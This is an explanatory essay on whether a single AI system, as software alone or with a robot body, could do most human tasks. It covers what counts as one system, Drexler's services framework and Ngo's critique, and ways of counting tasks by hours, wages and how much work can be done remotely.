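# Whether one AI system could do most human tasks, as software or with a robot body

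## The claim and its four parts

General-purpose AI is software that can perform many unrelated kinds of task, such as summarising a contract and describing a photograph. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with narrow AI, which does one thing or a few very similar things, such as ranking search results or playing chess. A much larger claim is that a single AI system, given suitable parts such as memory, tools, sensors or a robot body, will be able to do most of the tasks humans do.

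That sentence makes four assertions, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for the others:

1. **One system does the work.** A thousand programs, each built for its own trade, would not count, even if between them they covered every trade there is.
2. **The tasks amount to most of what humans do.** A system that could do all office work and nothing else might meet this condition or miss it, depending on how one counts tasks.
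3. **Whatever people add is a component.** It helps the system do the work and does not do the work in its place. A chat program that passes every chess position to a chess engine, and then repeats the engine's move, cannot play chess.
4. **The system has a stated form.** It is software only, acting through files, screens and network connections, or it is embodied, sensing and acting in the physical world through a robot or some other machine.

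The assertion about form divides the claim into two forecasts, though it may seem trivially true because any system either has a body or lacks one. The first forecast is that software alone could do most human tasks, and the second is that a system with a robot body could. The second could be right even if the first is wrong. The reverse is hard to imagine, because connecting a robot arm to software that already does most human tasks would not take any of those tasks away. The software forecast is therefore more demanding, and the embodied forecast follows from it.

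### Where the claim comes from

The idea of a general program to which people add whatever a given subject requires goes back to the 1950s. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon presented their General Problem Solver, or GPS, at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and the magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed the paper in July. GPS works on problems that can be described using objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. The program's main method, means-ends analysis, compares the current object with the goal, finds a difference between them, and looks for an operator that affects that difference. If the program can't yet apply the operator, making that possible becomes a new, smaller problem. The paper gives the example of a parent who wants to take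 a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can change. But the car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent needs a telephone to tell the shop.

GPS itself contained nothing about logic or trigonometry. To make it prove theorems in logic, the programmers supplied definitions of the objects, twelve operators, a ranking of the differences, and a table of which operators affect which differences. For trigonometric identities, they supplied another set. Newell, Shaw and Simon called GPS "general" because its problem-solving methods stayed the same while the subject matter came from outside. This is an early form of one system plus the right components, and it invites the objection that much of what looks intelligent in a GPS proof may come from an added component, the table that people wrote. Newell, Shaw and Simon's partial answer was that one could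 easily write a program to let GPS infer the table for itself.

Newell later set a wider target. In *Soar* (1986), Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom described their field's ultimate goal as a structure that would let a system "perform the full range of cognitive tasks" and learn about those tasks. The term "cognitive tasks" usually covers work such as analysing a set of accounts, but not tasks that are partly or wholly physical, such as fitting a tap.

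Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as one that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They defined it by behaviour because they doubted that anyone could say clearly what intelligence is, or measure it on a single scale. They coined a new term because a familiar one, such as "artificial general intelligence", would have tied the survey to a particular camp. One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought it might have been better to specify "most", which could mean most professions, with astronomer and shop assistant counting equally, or the professions that most working people do.

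Compared with the four assertions, this definition specifies a standard (the typical human) and, loosely, an amount. It does not specify components or bodies, and the questionnaire mentions robotics only as one of the research approaches that respondents could tick. The definition also counts professions, whereas the claim counts tasks, and the two counts can differ widely. If every profession consisted of ten tasks and a system could do nine of the ten in each, it would do 90 per cent of the tasks but not one complete profession. Later expert surveys and forecasting questions use other wordings, so two people who give different dates may not be answering the same question.

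### One system or many, software or body

The number of systems and their form together give four possible outcomes. The examples are imaginary.

| | Software only | Embodied |
|---|---|---|
| **One system** | One model keeps a dentist's accounts, answers a pharmacy's telephone and teaches fractions by video. | The same model does all this and, connected to a wheeled robot with two arms, also makes hotel beds and changes tap washers. |
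| **Many systems** | An office uses one program for bookkeeping, another for translation and a third for reading X-rays. Each is useless at the others' work. | A warehouse runs a picking arm, a floor cleaner and a driverless lorry, each with its own separately trained controller. |

Only the upper row can make the claim true. The embodied cell does so once its list of tasks covers most of what humans do, provided that the robot does not come with trained skills of its own. The software cell does so only if most human tasks don't require hands. The lower row could change an economy just as much and the claim would still be false, so seeing machines do every job in a warehouse is not enough to tell whether the claim is true.

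Some cases are hard to place in the table. For example, a program with no body can phone a plumber to fix a tap. The program acts only through a digital interface, so it counts as software only, but the plumber does the repair. If the repair counted as the program's own task, any program that can make phone calls would count as able to do nearly everything.

### From a model to an agent

A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is one trained neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that its developer has adjusted on examples until inputs yield useful outputs. It does nothing until it receives input, such as text and images, and then it produces text. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish a model from a system. They give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT joins several models to a chat window, web access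 and other software.

The software that lets a model act is called the harness, or scaffolding by some writers. Suppose someone asks whether a customer has paid an invoice. The harness sends the model the question and a list of available tools. The model outputs a line of text meaning "open the March bank statement". The harness reads that line, opens the file and sends back the contents. The model then outputs a search for the invoice number, and the exchange continues until the model outputs an answer or the harness reaches a limit on the number of turns. A tool is a function that the model can call in this way. Tools are one kind of component. A component is anything that people add to a model without retraining it, such as memory, sensors, a control interface or a whole robot body.

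The weights stay the same throughout. What grows is the record that the harness keeps. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, write the loop in two lines, which in slightly simplified notation are

uₜ ~ π( · | Hₜ, ℓ)

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ‖ (uₜ, zₜ)

Here ℓ is the instruction, Hₜ is the history of everything observed, requested and returned up to turn t, and π is the model. The sign ~ means that the model picks its decision uₜ at random, with some decisions more likely than others, so the same situation can lead to different actions. The second line adds the decision and its result, zₜ, to the history, and the next turn begins from there. The model's weights stay fixed, so anything the agent appears to learn during a task is stored in the history.

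A model running in such a loop is usually called an agent, but Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no widely accepted definition of the term. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic emphasizes that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. The four assertions don't depend on which definition is used. The harness matters more, because any measured result depends on both the model and the harness. Published robot agents differed in several respects at once, so nobody could tell which differences produced the gains. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, therefore set out to test harness designs one at a time around GPT-6 Astra.

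### The same loop with a robot

The loop hardly changes when the model works with a robot arm instead of a bank statement. In one experiment in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the model receives three colour images, one from a camera on the robot's head and one from each wrist, along with the measured positions of the joints and grippers. For each arm, it outputs a target position in metres, a target orientation, and a command to open or close the gripper. After the arms move, the model receives new images and measurements and chooses again.

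In robotics, a policy is whatever maps a robot's observations to its next action. The usual kind is a robot-trained model, meaning one trained on robot data. This is most often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands many times a second. In a common hybrid design, a general-purpose model chooses the next subgoal and a VLA controls the movement. Zhou and colleagues point out that when such a hybrid succeeds, it is difficult to credit the success to the general-purpose model alone.

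Direct control removes that difficulty because the general-purpose model chooses the motion targets itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set two rules for this in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. No learned policy may stand between the model and the robot, and the model's weights must stay fixed, with no robot-specific or task-specific fine-tuning (further training) for the evaluation. Their harness may still calculate which joint angles bring the hand to the chosen point, since that is geometry. It may not offer ready-made "pick" or "place" commands, because these would solve part of the task outside the model. These rules apply the distinction between a component and a substitute to one particular machine. The fine-tuning rule covers only what the testers did, so OpenAI may have used robot data when it originally trained the model.

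An attempt is zero-shot if the system makes it without demonstrations of, or training on, the task under test. The system may still receive a description of the task. In the main runs by Zhang and colleagues, which they call zero-shot, the model received a written "recipe" that described each task and the stages that earn points but gave no sequence of actions. In the experiment with the three cameras, GPT-6 Astra first studied ten demonstrations of most of the tasks, so those attempts were not zero-shot, even though the model's weights did not change. For eight further tasks, it studied 340 demonstrations of other tasks and none of the task itself. Those attempts were zero-shot under this definition, but the difference matters when comparing them with runs that had no demonstrations at all.

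Robot tests often use two measures. The success rate is the percentage of attempts that meet the full criterion for the task. The score gives credit for partial completion, and Zhang and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the average reward for progress through a task by 100. Suppose a robot has to put three cups on a rack, each worth a third of the reward, and in each of ten attempts it places two and drops the last. Its success rate is 0 per cent and its score is about 67. Someone who wants all the cups put away will care mostly about the success rate. In simulated tests, the simulator, not the model's own report, determines whether an attempt succeeded.

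### Able to do, used to do, cheaper to use

The claim is about ability, not adoption. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that something can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. They define adoption as people or organisations starting to use a technology in their daily practice. A system might draft wills as well as a solicitor but go unused in a country whose law requires a solicitor's signature. A company might also use a chatbot on its complaints line even though it fails half the callers. Figures on how many firms use AI are therefore only indirect evidence about the claim.

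Whether a system can do a task is separate from what the task costs. A robot that clears a dinner table correctly but takes forty minutes and a hundred dollars' worth of computing can do the task, though no restaurant would buy it. Even a system that was better than people at these tasks would not put everyone out of work. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, the ability to produce something at a lower opportunity cost, which means giving up less of whatever else one could have produced. Suppose a system writes both contracts and letters of condolence better than a clerk does. If computing time is scarce and earns far more on contracts, the firm will leave the letters to the clerk. The claim could therefore be true even while people kept doing tasks that the system could do better.

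It is less clear whether the claim covers speed than whether it covers price. In Müller and Bostrom's definition, "at least as well as a typical human" could refer to the quality of the result alone or also to the time it takes. Speed is part of doing a waiter's job well, but it hardly matters when transcribing a parish archive.

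## What counts as one system

"One AI system" could mean a single trained network or everything a large company sells under one brand. The company's full range could do far more than any one network in it, so a claim about "one AI system" may be true only in the broader sense. Some forecasting questions, such as those on the site Metaculus, therefore require the system to be "unified", but a system can be unified in more than one way.

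### Four meanings, from strict to loose

Under the strictest definition, one system is a single trained network with one set of weights. The harness around the network counts as equipment and may change from task to task, so the same network could keep a hotel's accounts through one interface and replace the hotel's tap washers through another. If the developer fine-tunes a second copy for plumbing, that copy is a different system. Results from different models, including successive versions of one product, cannot be combined. If one company's model passes a law exam and another company's model folds laundry, no system has done both.

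"One system" can also mean one model with a fixed harness, including its memory files, tools and standing instructions. This is looser than counting the model alone, because the system gets credit for what it looks up as well as for what its weights encode. But it is also more demanding, because the whole system has to stay the same for every task, and nobody may write a new control interface just before a test. For the embodied forecast, the system would need a robot attached from the start, or the means to connect itself to one.

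An even looser definition counts an agent that calls specialist models as tools. A lead model receives the request, keeps track of the goal and passes parts of the work to other trained models, such as one that reads X-rays, one that predicts the weather or one that moves a robot arm. This makes the claim much easier to satisfy, because the agent can do a new kind of work whenever someone adds a specialist. It also makes the claim less meaningful, because an agent with ten thousand specialists might succeed at nearly everything and show only that its lead model can choose the right specialist for each task.

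In the loosest sense, one system is a product or organisation made of many services. The services share a name, login or owner, but none of them has to have any information about the others. A warehouse of separately trained machines would count as one system if one firm ran them all. On this definition, the claim that one system could do most human tasks is almost the same as the forecast that machines of some kind will do them.

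### General capability from many services

General AI could take just this loose form, according to Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and nothing tighter is necessary. Drexler, who had earlier worked on nanotechnology, called it Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People value AI systems for the tasks that the systems perform for them. A task performed for a client is a service, and the client may be another program.
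2. Complex services can consist of narrower ones, some of which only select and coordinate others.
3. No single service needs every competence. A translation program might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology and still do nothing except translate.
4. To meet a general demand, it is therefore enough to be able to add new competences when people ask for them.
5. Adding a competence is itself a series of tasks, such as designing, training and testing software. If AI can automate human tasks in general, it can automate these.
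6. A program that builds a new service need not change itself, and need not be able to perform the service that it builds.
7. So a pool of bounded services, including the service of developing new services, can become fully general without containing a general agent.

*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), presented at a workshop in Puerto Rico that January, concludes that "Automated service development is general intelligence". On this view, the general capacity is "not itself a thing or an agent".

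The argument is weaker evidence against the claim than it may look, because its conclusion, that nobody needs a general agent, leaves open whether somebody will build one. Drexler thought somebody probably would, unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to. The argument does remove one common reason for believing the claim, which is that only a single general agent could satisfy a general demand for intelligent work.

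A complete set of AI services would include one that gave users a seamless interface to all the others. Someone typing requests into it could not tell whether one model or ten thousand programs had produced the answers. Good performance therefore cannot show that there is one system, except in the loosest sense, and a tester has to know what is behind the interface.

### The case for a single agent

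In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) doubted that combining narrow services into complex ones would work well enough to compete with a unified agent. He argued that many complex tasks do not divide cleanly. To write the comments, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and essays. That impression drew on a wide range of background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. If one service understood the ideas and another wrote the essay, the first would have to pass on its understanding, and a summary might leave out something the second later turned out to need.

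Ngo objected only to parts whose jobs and connections people have to specify, or even understand, because networks that learn their own internal organisation already tended to do better. If a service didn't have to be a part that people specify or understand, he remarked, each lobe of the human brain would count as one.

He also objected on economic grounds. People use largely the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a hundred services each have to read instructions, follow an argument and guess what a customer meant, building those abilities once is probably cheaper. A system that could also learn new tasks as fast as people do would not need a separate service for each, and would be a general AI in the ordinary sense.

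The pool of services also needs a coordinator to decide which ones to combine for a task nobody has met before. Ngo thought that doing this well would take a broad understanding of the world, so the generality that Drexler had spread across the pool would reappear in the coordinator. Ngo expected Drexler to answer that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. In that case, their disagreement is about whether such a coordinator could match a unified one.

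An aircraft manufacturer can build aircraft even though no employee could design a whole one and no coordinator knows everything, which favours Drexler. But every employee can read a memo, notice that a drawing makes no sense and ask a colleague about it. Narrow programs lack these general abilities, so the example doesn't show that a pool of them could do the same.

Ngo was nevertheless sympathetic to part of the forecast, that services would replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before "one unified system" could do nearly all cognitive tasks. For example, networks might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding law as people do.

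Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one language model could translate, summarise, hold a conversation and write code. He accepted that this significantly weakened, but did not destroy, his argument that giving one system broad abilities makes it harder to build. He also thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed. He kept the framework, however. Developers were still adapting general models to narrow roles with prompts and extra training, and he expected the leading products to combine several models.

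Drexler and Ngo may have been arguing partly about different things, since bounded services can share weights. Dividing work into services therefore does not settle how many systems there are. A town council could run parking appeals, library renewals and translation as separate services, each with its own instructions and records, and use the same network for all three.

### Where official definitions draw the line

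Regulators have a similar problem, because some laws place different duties on suppliers of models and suppliers of systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers, laws and technical standards. They counted 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of an AI model, and the definitions disagree on where a model ends and a system begins.

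The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose wording has influenced most other definitions, has changed what it counts as a model. In 2019 it described a model as a representation of the system's surroundings, while a separate part called the operational logic turned inputs into outputs. In 2022 it merged the two under the name "AI model", and by 2024 the term covered input-output functions in general. A robot policy learned by trial and error therefore counted as a model in 2024 but not in 2019. The 2019 version also allowed a system's sensors and actuators, the parts that take in information and act on the world, to be human, so taken literally, a plumber telephoned by a program could be part of that program's system.

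Other definitions separate models from systems differently. A 2022 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) still treats a model as a representation of something. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds a component, such as a user interface. Under a 2024 definition by Sharkey and colleagues, which Sun and colleagues cite, a model can count as a system with nothing added. Companies also use the terms differently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filters that are part of the product. A result reported for a model may therefore come from the model and other components together.

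For neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose a distinction between a model and a system. A model is the trained weights plus the architecture, meaning the exact specification of how to compute with them. A system is one or more models, an interface to some environment, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. Standing instructions, retrieved documents and settings are therefore not part of the model. Several trained parts of a network form one model if they work together to produce a single inference that none of them can produce alone.

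A developer could pass this test fairly easily by putting a thousand separately trained specialist models behind a shared input layer, so that none will run without it. The result would arguably be one model, though each specialist could still do only its own kind of task. Sun and colleagues were writing for regulators, who need to know which company is responsible for which part. A shared input layer may be enough for that purpose, but a forecaster needs to know which parts of the system performed the task.

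### Six hard cases

All six cases below count as one system under the loosest meaning. The table shows whether each one also counts under the other three. In the last row, the person's brain takes the place of the weights.

| Case | One set of weights | One model with a fixed harness | One agent with specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture-of-experts network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A product that routes queries between models | No | No | No, if the router only sorts queries |
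| A thousand copies of one model | Yes | Yes, if the software that connects them never changes | Only if one copy directs the rest |
| A language model that calls a chess engine | Yes, but the network does not play the chess | Yes, if the engine is always attached | Yes |
| A language model that hands motion to a robot policy | No | No | Yes |
| A person with a calculator | Yes, for what the person does unaided | Yes, if the calculator is always to hand | Yes |

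A mixture-of-experts network contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small trained router that passes each piece of the input to only a few of them. Developers can make such a network much larger without needing proportionally more computation. Drexler likened the design to the brain, where different tasks activate different tissue. Sun and colleagues count the experts and the router as one model because they produce one inference together and their developers did not design them to operate separately.

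Some products use a router to send each whole query to one of several complete models, perhaps a cheap one for small talk and a slow one for algebra. Each model could answer alone, and a user may not notice that there is more than one. If the cheap model writes a letter of condolence and the slow one solves an equation, no single model has done both.

Adapters fall somewhere between these two cases. An adapter is a small set of extra trained weights that a developer attaches to a frozen network, and Sun and colleagues treat it as part of the model because nobody uses it alone. But suppose a firm trains a hundred adapters, one for each trade, and swaps them in as needed. The hundred combinations share nearly all their weights, but the firm had to train each adapter for its trade, so these adapters are not components in the sense of the claim. It seems safest to count the combinations as a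 hundred closely related models.

A thousand copies of one model raise the opposite difficulty, because they share all their weights and may share nothing else. If a hotel runs one copy at the front desk and another on the telephone, the front desk's record may show that the guest in room 12 is deaf while the other copy keeps phoning the room. For tasks that one copy could do given more time, such as transcribing a thousand pages, the extra copies add only speed, so the ability belongs to the model. When a task needs many workers at once, as playing a symphony does, the ability belongs to the group and not to any one copy.

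A language model that calls a chess engine is one agent, and the agent plays chess well even though the network alone does not. The network can still do the main part of some tasks that involve chess. If the task is to teach a nervous beginner, the model may use the engine to check a line of play and do the teaching itself.

In a hybrid design, a language model hands motion to a robot policy, and both matter to nearly every task. If the policy accepts written instructions, a person could also operate it by typing them, so the two are separate models by the test of Sun and colleagues. If a developer instead trained a part for producing motion that could run only on the language model's internal signals, the two parts would divide the work in the same way but count as one model.

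An accountant with a calculator can prepare a tax return. The accountant decides what to add up, and any working calculator would give the same sum. But in a test of mental arithmetic, the calculator would do the whole task. So no single list of permitted tools can work for every task.

### What two tasks must share

A court in Shanghai has dealt with a similar question about blame. It convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material and, as Sun and colleagues report, placed the fault with the app and not with the underlying model, because the developers' additions had drawn out the behaviour. Credit for success can likewise go to whatever made the difference. A workable rule is:

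*Success on two tasks belongs to the same system if the same weights produced the decisions on which each success depended, with no retraining in between, and if one goal, one memory and one context connected the decisions within each task.*

This is the strictest of the four meanings, plus a condition on what happens within a task. Both tasks have to use the same weights, but the goal, memory and context only have to be shared within each task.

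A system does not need a memory that spans different tasks to count as one system. A model that keeps accounts on Monday and retains nothing of them when it teaches fractions on Tuesday can still do both. Drexler gives the example of an expert who cannot form long-term memories because of a drug or brain defect, and whose intelligence people would still recognise. But if a single task runs over several days or several copies of the model, a record must pass between those days or copies. For example, a receptionist who forgets a complaint about a broken lamp before the electrician arrives has not dealt with it.

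Context is the information available when the system makes a decision. Ngo's difficulty with the divided essay was about context, because the part that writes needs the findings of the part that understands. Lassiter and Bent call a system's ability to stay logically consistent across memory, context and intent "temporal coherence", which is close to what the rule requires within a task.

The parts of one system can share a goal even when their instructions conflict. One copy of a model might draft a contract while another searches the draft for flaws, but both serve the client's request for a sound contract. Drexler favoured setting critics against proposers, though he wanted the critics to be independent systems.

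Under this rule, the harness can vary between tasks, because the claim allows the system to have suitable parts. A robot arm, for example, is more useful for making beds than for bookkeeping. But an engineer who writes a new harness for every task has made some of the decisions in advance, and the only way to find out how much those decisions contributed is to measure it.

Suppose a general-purpose model keeps a hotel's accounts and also makes its beds by controlling a robot directly. Both successes belong to the model. If it instead passes the bed-making to a separate trained policy, the success at bed-making belongs to the model and the policy together. They form one agent that can do both jobs, although no single set of weights can do both.

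## Which tasks count as most, and how many software can do

Whether an AI system can do "most" human tasks depends on how people count them. Suppose a system can do a hotel's bookkeeping and make its beds. On a list of tasks, each counts once. If tasks are weighted by hours, bed-making counts for more, because the hotel spends many more hours on it. If those hours are weighted by pay, an hour of bookkeeping counts for more than an hour of bed-making. The count also depends on whether it includes unpaid work, since most people who make a bed on any given morning do it at home without pay.

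### What people could count

If we count kinds of task, the meaning of "most" depends on how finely the tasks are divided. The usual list is O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks more than 900 occupations down into short statements of what workers do. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used it to identify the work activities in 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. O\*NET has several levels: about 19,000 tasks, each specific to one occupation; about 2,000 detailed activities that recur across occupations; 332 broader activities; and 41 general ones. "Half of all kinds of task" could therefore mean half of 19,000 or half of 41. One of the 41 is communicating with people outside the organisation, which covers both answering a complaint by e-mail and greeting a visitor at the door. If a system can do only the first, somebody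 has to decide whether to count the whole activity as one it can do.

Many of the 19,000 tasks also combine several actions. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, split them into activities with a verb and an object, such as "Select method". This reduced 20,950 task statements to 15,989 activities, presumably because different occupations share so many of them. The number of kinds of task therefore depends partly on who draws up the list.

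A list of kinds of task also ignores how often people do each one, so repairing church organs counts as much as driving a lorry. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them corrects for that. However, O\*NET records how often workers do a task, on a scale from once a year or less to every hour or more, but not how long it takes.

Wages are a third unit. They measure what employers will pay for, which matters to economists, but they leave out unpaid work. A task's share of total wages also changes when machines take it over. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that agriculture made up most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies but makes up only 1 or 2 per cent of US output today, after machines made farming much more productive. A system that could do all farm work would have covered most of the economy in those societies, but it would cover almost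 none of the US economy now. If software made bookkeeping nearly free, bookkeepers' share of wages would collapse, and a system that could do bookkeeping would seem to cover less human work than before. A forecast based on wages therefore has to state which year's wages it uses.

The fourth possibility is to count occupations, which is the strictest option if the system must be able to do the whole job. The widest option is to count everything people do, paid or not. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that O\*NET leaves out housework and volunteering, so estimates that rely on it omit ordinary human tasks such as cooking supper, bathing a child or sitting with a dying parent, some of which require hands.

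### An invented example

Suppose that all work falls into three groups. Digital tasks need only a computer and a connection. Physical tasks require somebody to touch or move something. Mixed tasks usually involve both kinds of work, though people could reorganise some of them so that they need no physical work, as when a doctor sees a patient by video. Suppose also that a software-only system can do 90 per cent of the digital tasks, 30 per cent of the mixed ones and none of the physical ones, and that the tasks it can do within each group are of average length and pay.

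If digital, mixed and physical tasks take up 40, 35 and 25 per cent of paid working hours, the system covers

0.90 × 40 + 0.30 × 35 + 0 × 25 = 46.5 per cent of hours.

Digital work often pays better. If the three groups account for 55, 30 and 15 per cent of wages, the same system covers

0.90 × 55 + 0.30 × 30 + 0 × 15 = 58.5 per cent of wages.

So the same system can do most paid work measured by value, but less than half measured by time. If people also spend 50 hours on unpaid housework and care for every 100 paid hours, and 5 of those 50 are digital, 10 mixed and 35 physical, the system's share of total hours drops to 36 per cent.

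| What people count | Digital | Mixed | Physical | The system can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hours | 40% | 35% | 25% | 46.5% |
| Wages | 55% | 30% | 15% | 58.5% |
| Paid and unpaid hours | 30% | 30% | 40% | 36% |

All these numbers are invented, but they show which tasks a dispute about "most" is likely to depend on. By paid hours, the system would get just past half, at 50.5 per cent, if it did every digital task. It would also get past half if it did a little over 40 per cent of the mixed tasks instead of 30. Mixed tasks can therefore decide whether the system passes half, though they attract less attention than coding or plumbing. With unpaid hours included, doing every digital task would bring the system to only 39 per cent, and doing every mixed task as well would bring it to 60.

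### How much work people can do from home

No official statistic divides American work into these three groups. The nearest substitute is a pandemic-era estimate by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman of how many jobs people could do entirely from home. They searched the surveys behind O\*NET, in which workers describe the conditions of their jobs, for answers that would rule out working at home. According to Epoch AI, these included the average respondent using e-mail less than once a month or dealing with violent people at least once a week, or most respondents working outdoors every day. Dingel and Neiman concluded that people could do 37 per cent of US jobs from home, and that those jobs earned about 46 per cent of US wages. These two figures differ in the same way as the first two rows of the table, but they come from real data. The difference implies that jobs people can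 do at home pay roughly 45 per cent more, on average, than the others.

Estimates from this kind of survey depend on which questions are used. The Federal Reserve's *The Ability to Work Remotely* (2021) has one index of occupations that don't require physical presence and another of occupations that use e-mail, telephone and memos heavily. The first index puts 42 per cent of workers in remote-capable occupations in February 2020, up from 35 per cent in 2003. The second puts the share at almost 50 per cent, up from less than 10 per cent over the same period. Much of the rise in the second index may reflect the spread of e-mail, since some workers who now use it heavily, such as site foremen, still have to be on site.

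All of these figures are based on whole occupations. Epoch AI looked at individual tasks instead, using the language model GPT-4o to label every task in O\*NET by whether a person could do it entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. About 34 per cent could be done this way. The figure is rough because the author checked only a small random sample by hand, but it is close to a measure of the share of tasks that a software-only system could in principle do.

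Two other projects filtered the same database to get a set of tasks to study, not to estimate how much work is digital. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) kept tasks that people can complete on a computer, in occupations that mainly involve computers, which left 10,131 of 18,796. Its researchers noticed that GPT-4o had sometimes excluded occupations, such as nursing and teaching, that others consider exposed to AI. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) applied two similar criteria to the same 18,796 tasks, but also dropped those that workers do monthly or less often, which left 2,131.

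| Source | Unit | Condition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs | People can do the whole job at home | 37% |
| Dingel and Neiman | Wages | The same | 46% |
| Federal Reserve | Workers | The occupation needs no physical presence | 42% |
| Federal Reserve | Workers | The occupation relies on e-mail, telephone and memos | Almost 50% |
| Epoch AI | Tasks | People can do the task at home with a computer | 34% |
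| *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* | Tasks | Computer task in a computer occupation | 54% |
| *Future of Work with AI Agents* | Tasks | The same, and more than monthly | 11% |

The last three rows use essentially the same list of tasks, and GPT-4o labelled them each time, yet the results range from 11 to 54 per cent. Some of that spread comes from the extra conditions. Some must come from the wording of the questions, since fewer tasks passed Epoch AI's single test, which had no condition on the occupation, than passed the two-part filter that gave 54 per cent.

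These shares set upper limits for the software forecast. If Epoch AI's figure is right, a system that did every remote task perfectly and nothing else would cover only a third of the tasks on the list. Under the most generous of the three filters, it would have to do about 93 per cent of the tasks left after filtering to reach half of the full list. So if "most" refers to task statements, and people keep dividing up work as they do now, the software forecast is probably false however good the software gets. The forecast could still be true if "most" refers to wages. Dingel and Neiman's 46 per cent counts only jobs that people can do wholly from home. Other jobs include screen work too, so the share of wages that pays for digital tasks could well be above half, though nobody seems to have measured it.

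The ceilings can also move with the standard used to judge whether a task has been done. Epoch AI's author thinks the pandemic temporarily changed people's standards, which would help explain why so many more jobs passed Dingel and Neiman's test than his own. Doctors switched to video, for example, and some patients probably got worse care. A doctor on video can ask about a cough but can't listen to the patient's chest with a stethoscope. Counting a video consultation as the same task as an office visit moves medicine from the mixed group towards the digital one, even though the software hasn't changed.

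### Why one physical task does not make a physical job

Take a bookkeeper who works on a screen all week and on Friday afternoon carries a bag of cheques to the bank. If "physical job" means any job with a physical task in it, the bookkeeper has one, and so does almost everybody. Epoch AI's figures show how much this matters. Only about 13 per cent of occupations have five remote tasks among their five most important, and only 18 per cent have three among their top three, although a third of all tasks are remote. (If remote tasks were scattered across occupations at random, fewer than one occupation in two hundred would get five out of five, so they do cluster in certain jobs, but not nearly enough to divide the economy into desk jobs and manual ones.)

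The opposite mistake is to write off every task in a manual job. Pest control workers crawl under floors, but they also write down what they did there. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), an index of how far AI could affect occupations, lists "Record work activities performed" as one of their tasks and rates it as directly exposed, meaning that an AI system could cut the time it takes by more than half. A filter that first removes occupations without much computer use will miss this task.

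Tomlinson and colleagues count a task as physical if it requires touching or moving objects or people, apart from typing or using a mouse. An electrician wiring a house from a ladder and a nurse practitioner giving an injection are doing physical tasks, but a chief executive planning company policy is not. They had GPT-5 apply this test to all 18,796 tasks, and two people then labelled a sample of 200. One person agreed with the model on 183 tasks and the other on 184, and the two agreed with each other on 181. So the test seems clear enough to use, at least for task descriptions in a database. It also correctly classifies the bookkeeper's trip to the bank as physical and the rest of the bookkeeper's week as not physical.

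How much the trip matters to the job is another question. Tomlinson and colleagues give each task a weight of

2^importance × relevance,

where importance is the average rating from 1 to 5 that surveyed workers give the task, and relevance is the fraction of them who say it is part of their job. Each extra point of importance doubles the weight, so a task rated 5 counts eight times as much as an equally common task rated 2. This keeps the cheques in proportion. It may do less well with a surgeon, for whom the operation is one line among many and the reason for all the others. A system that could write the notes, read the scans and advise the patient would do most of a surgeon's listed tasks, and the hospital would still need a surgeon.

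### Whether general AI has to include physical tasks

Definitions of general AI differ on this point. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist, proposed an "employment test". To pass it, machines must do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and their progress is the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. Roofing and cleaning count because people are paid to do them, but unpaid housework does not. Nilsson hoped for systems that could learn new jobs as employees do, rather than a separate program for each job, but either approach would raise the fraction.

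*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts AI systems into levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. A "competent" general system has to match at least the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and higher levels require higher percentiles. The paper doesn't require a system to do physical tasks or have a robot body, though Morris and her colleagues think a body would make a system more general.

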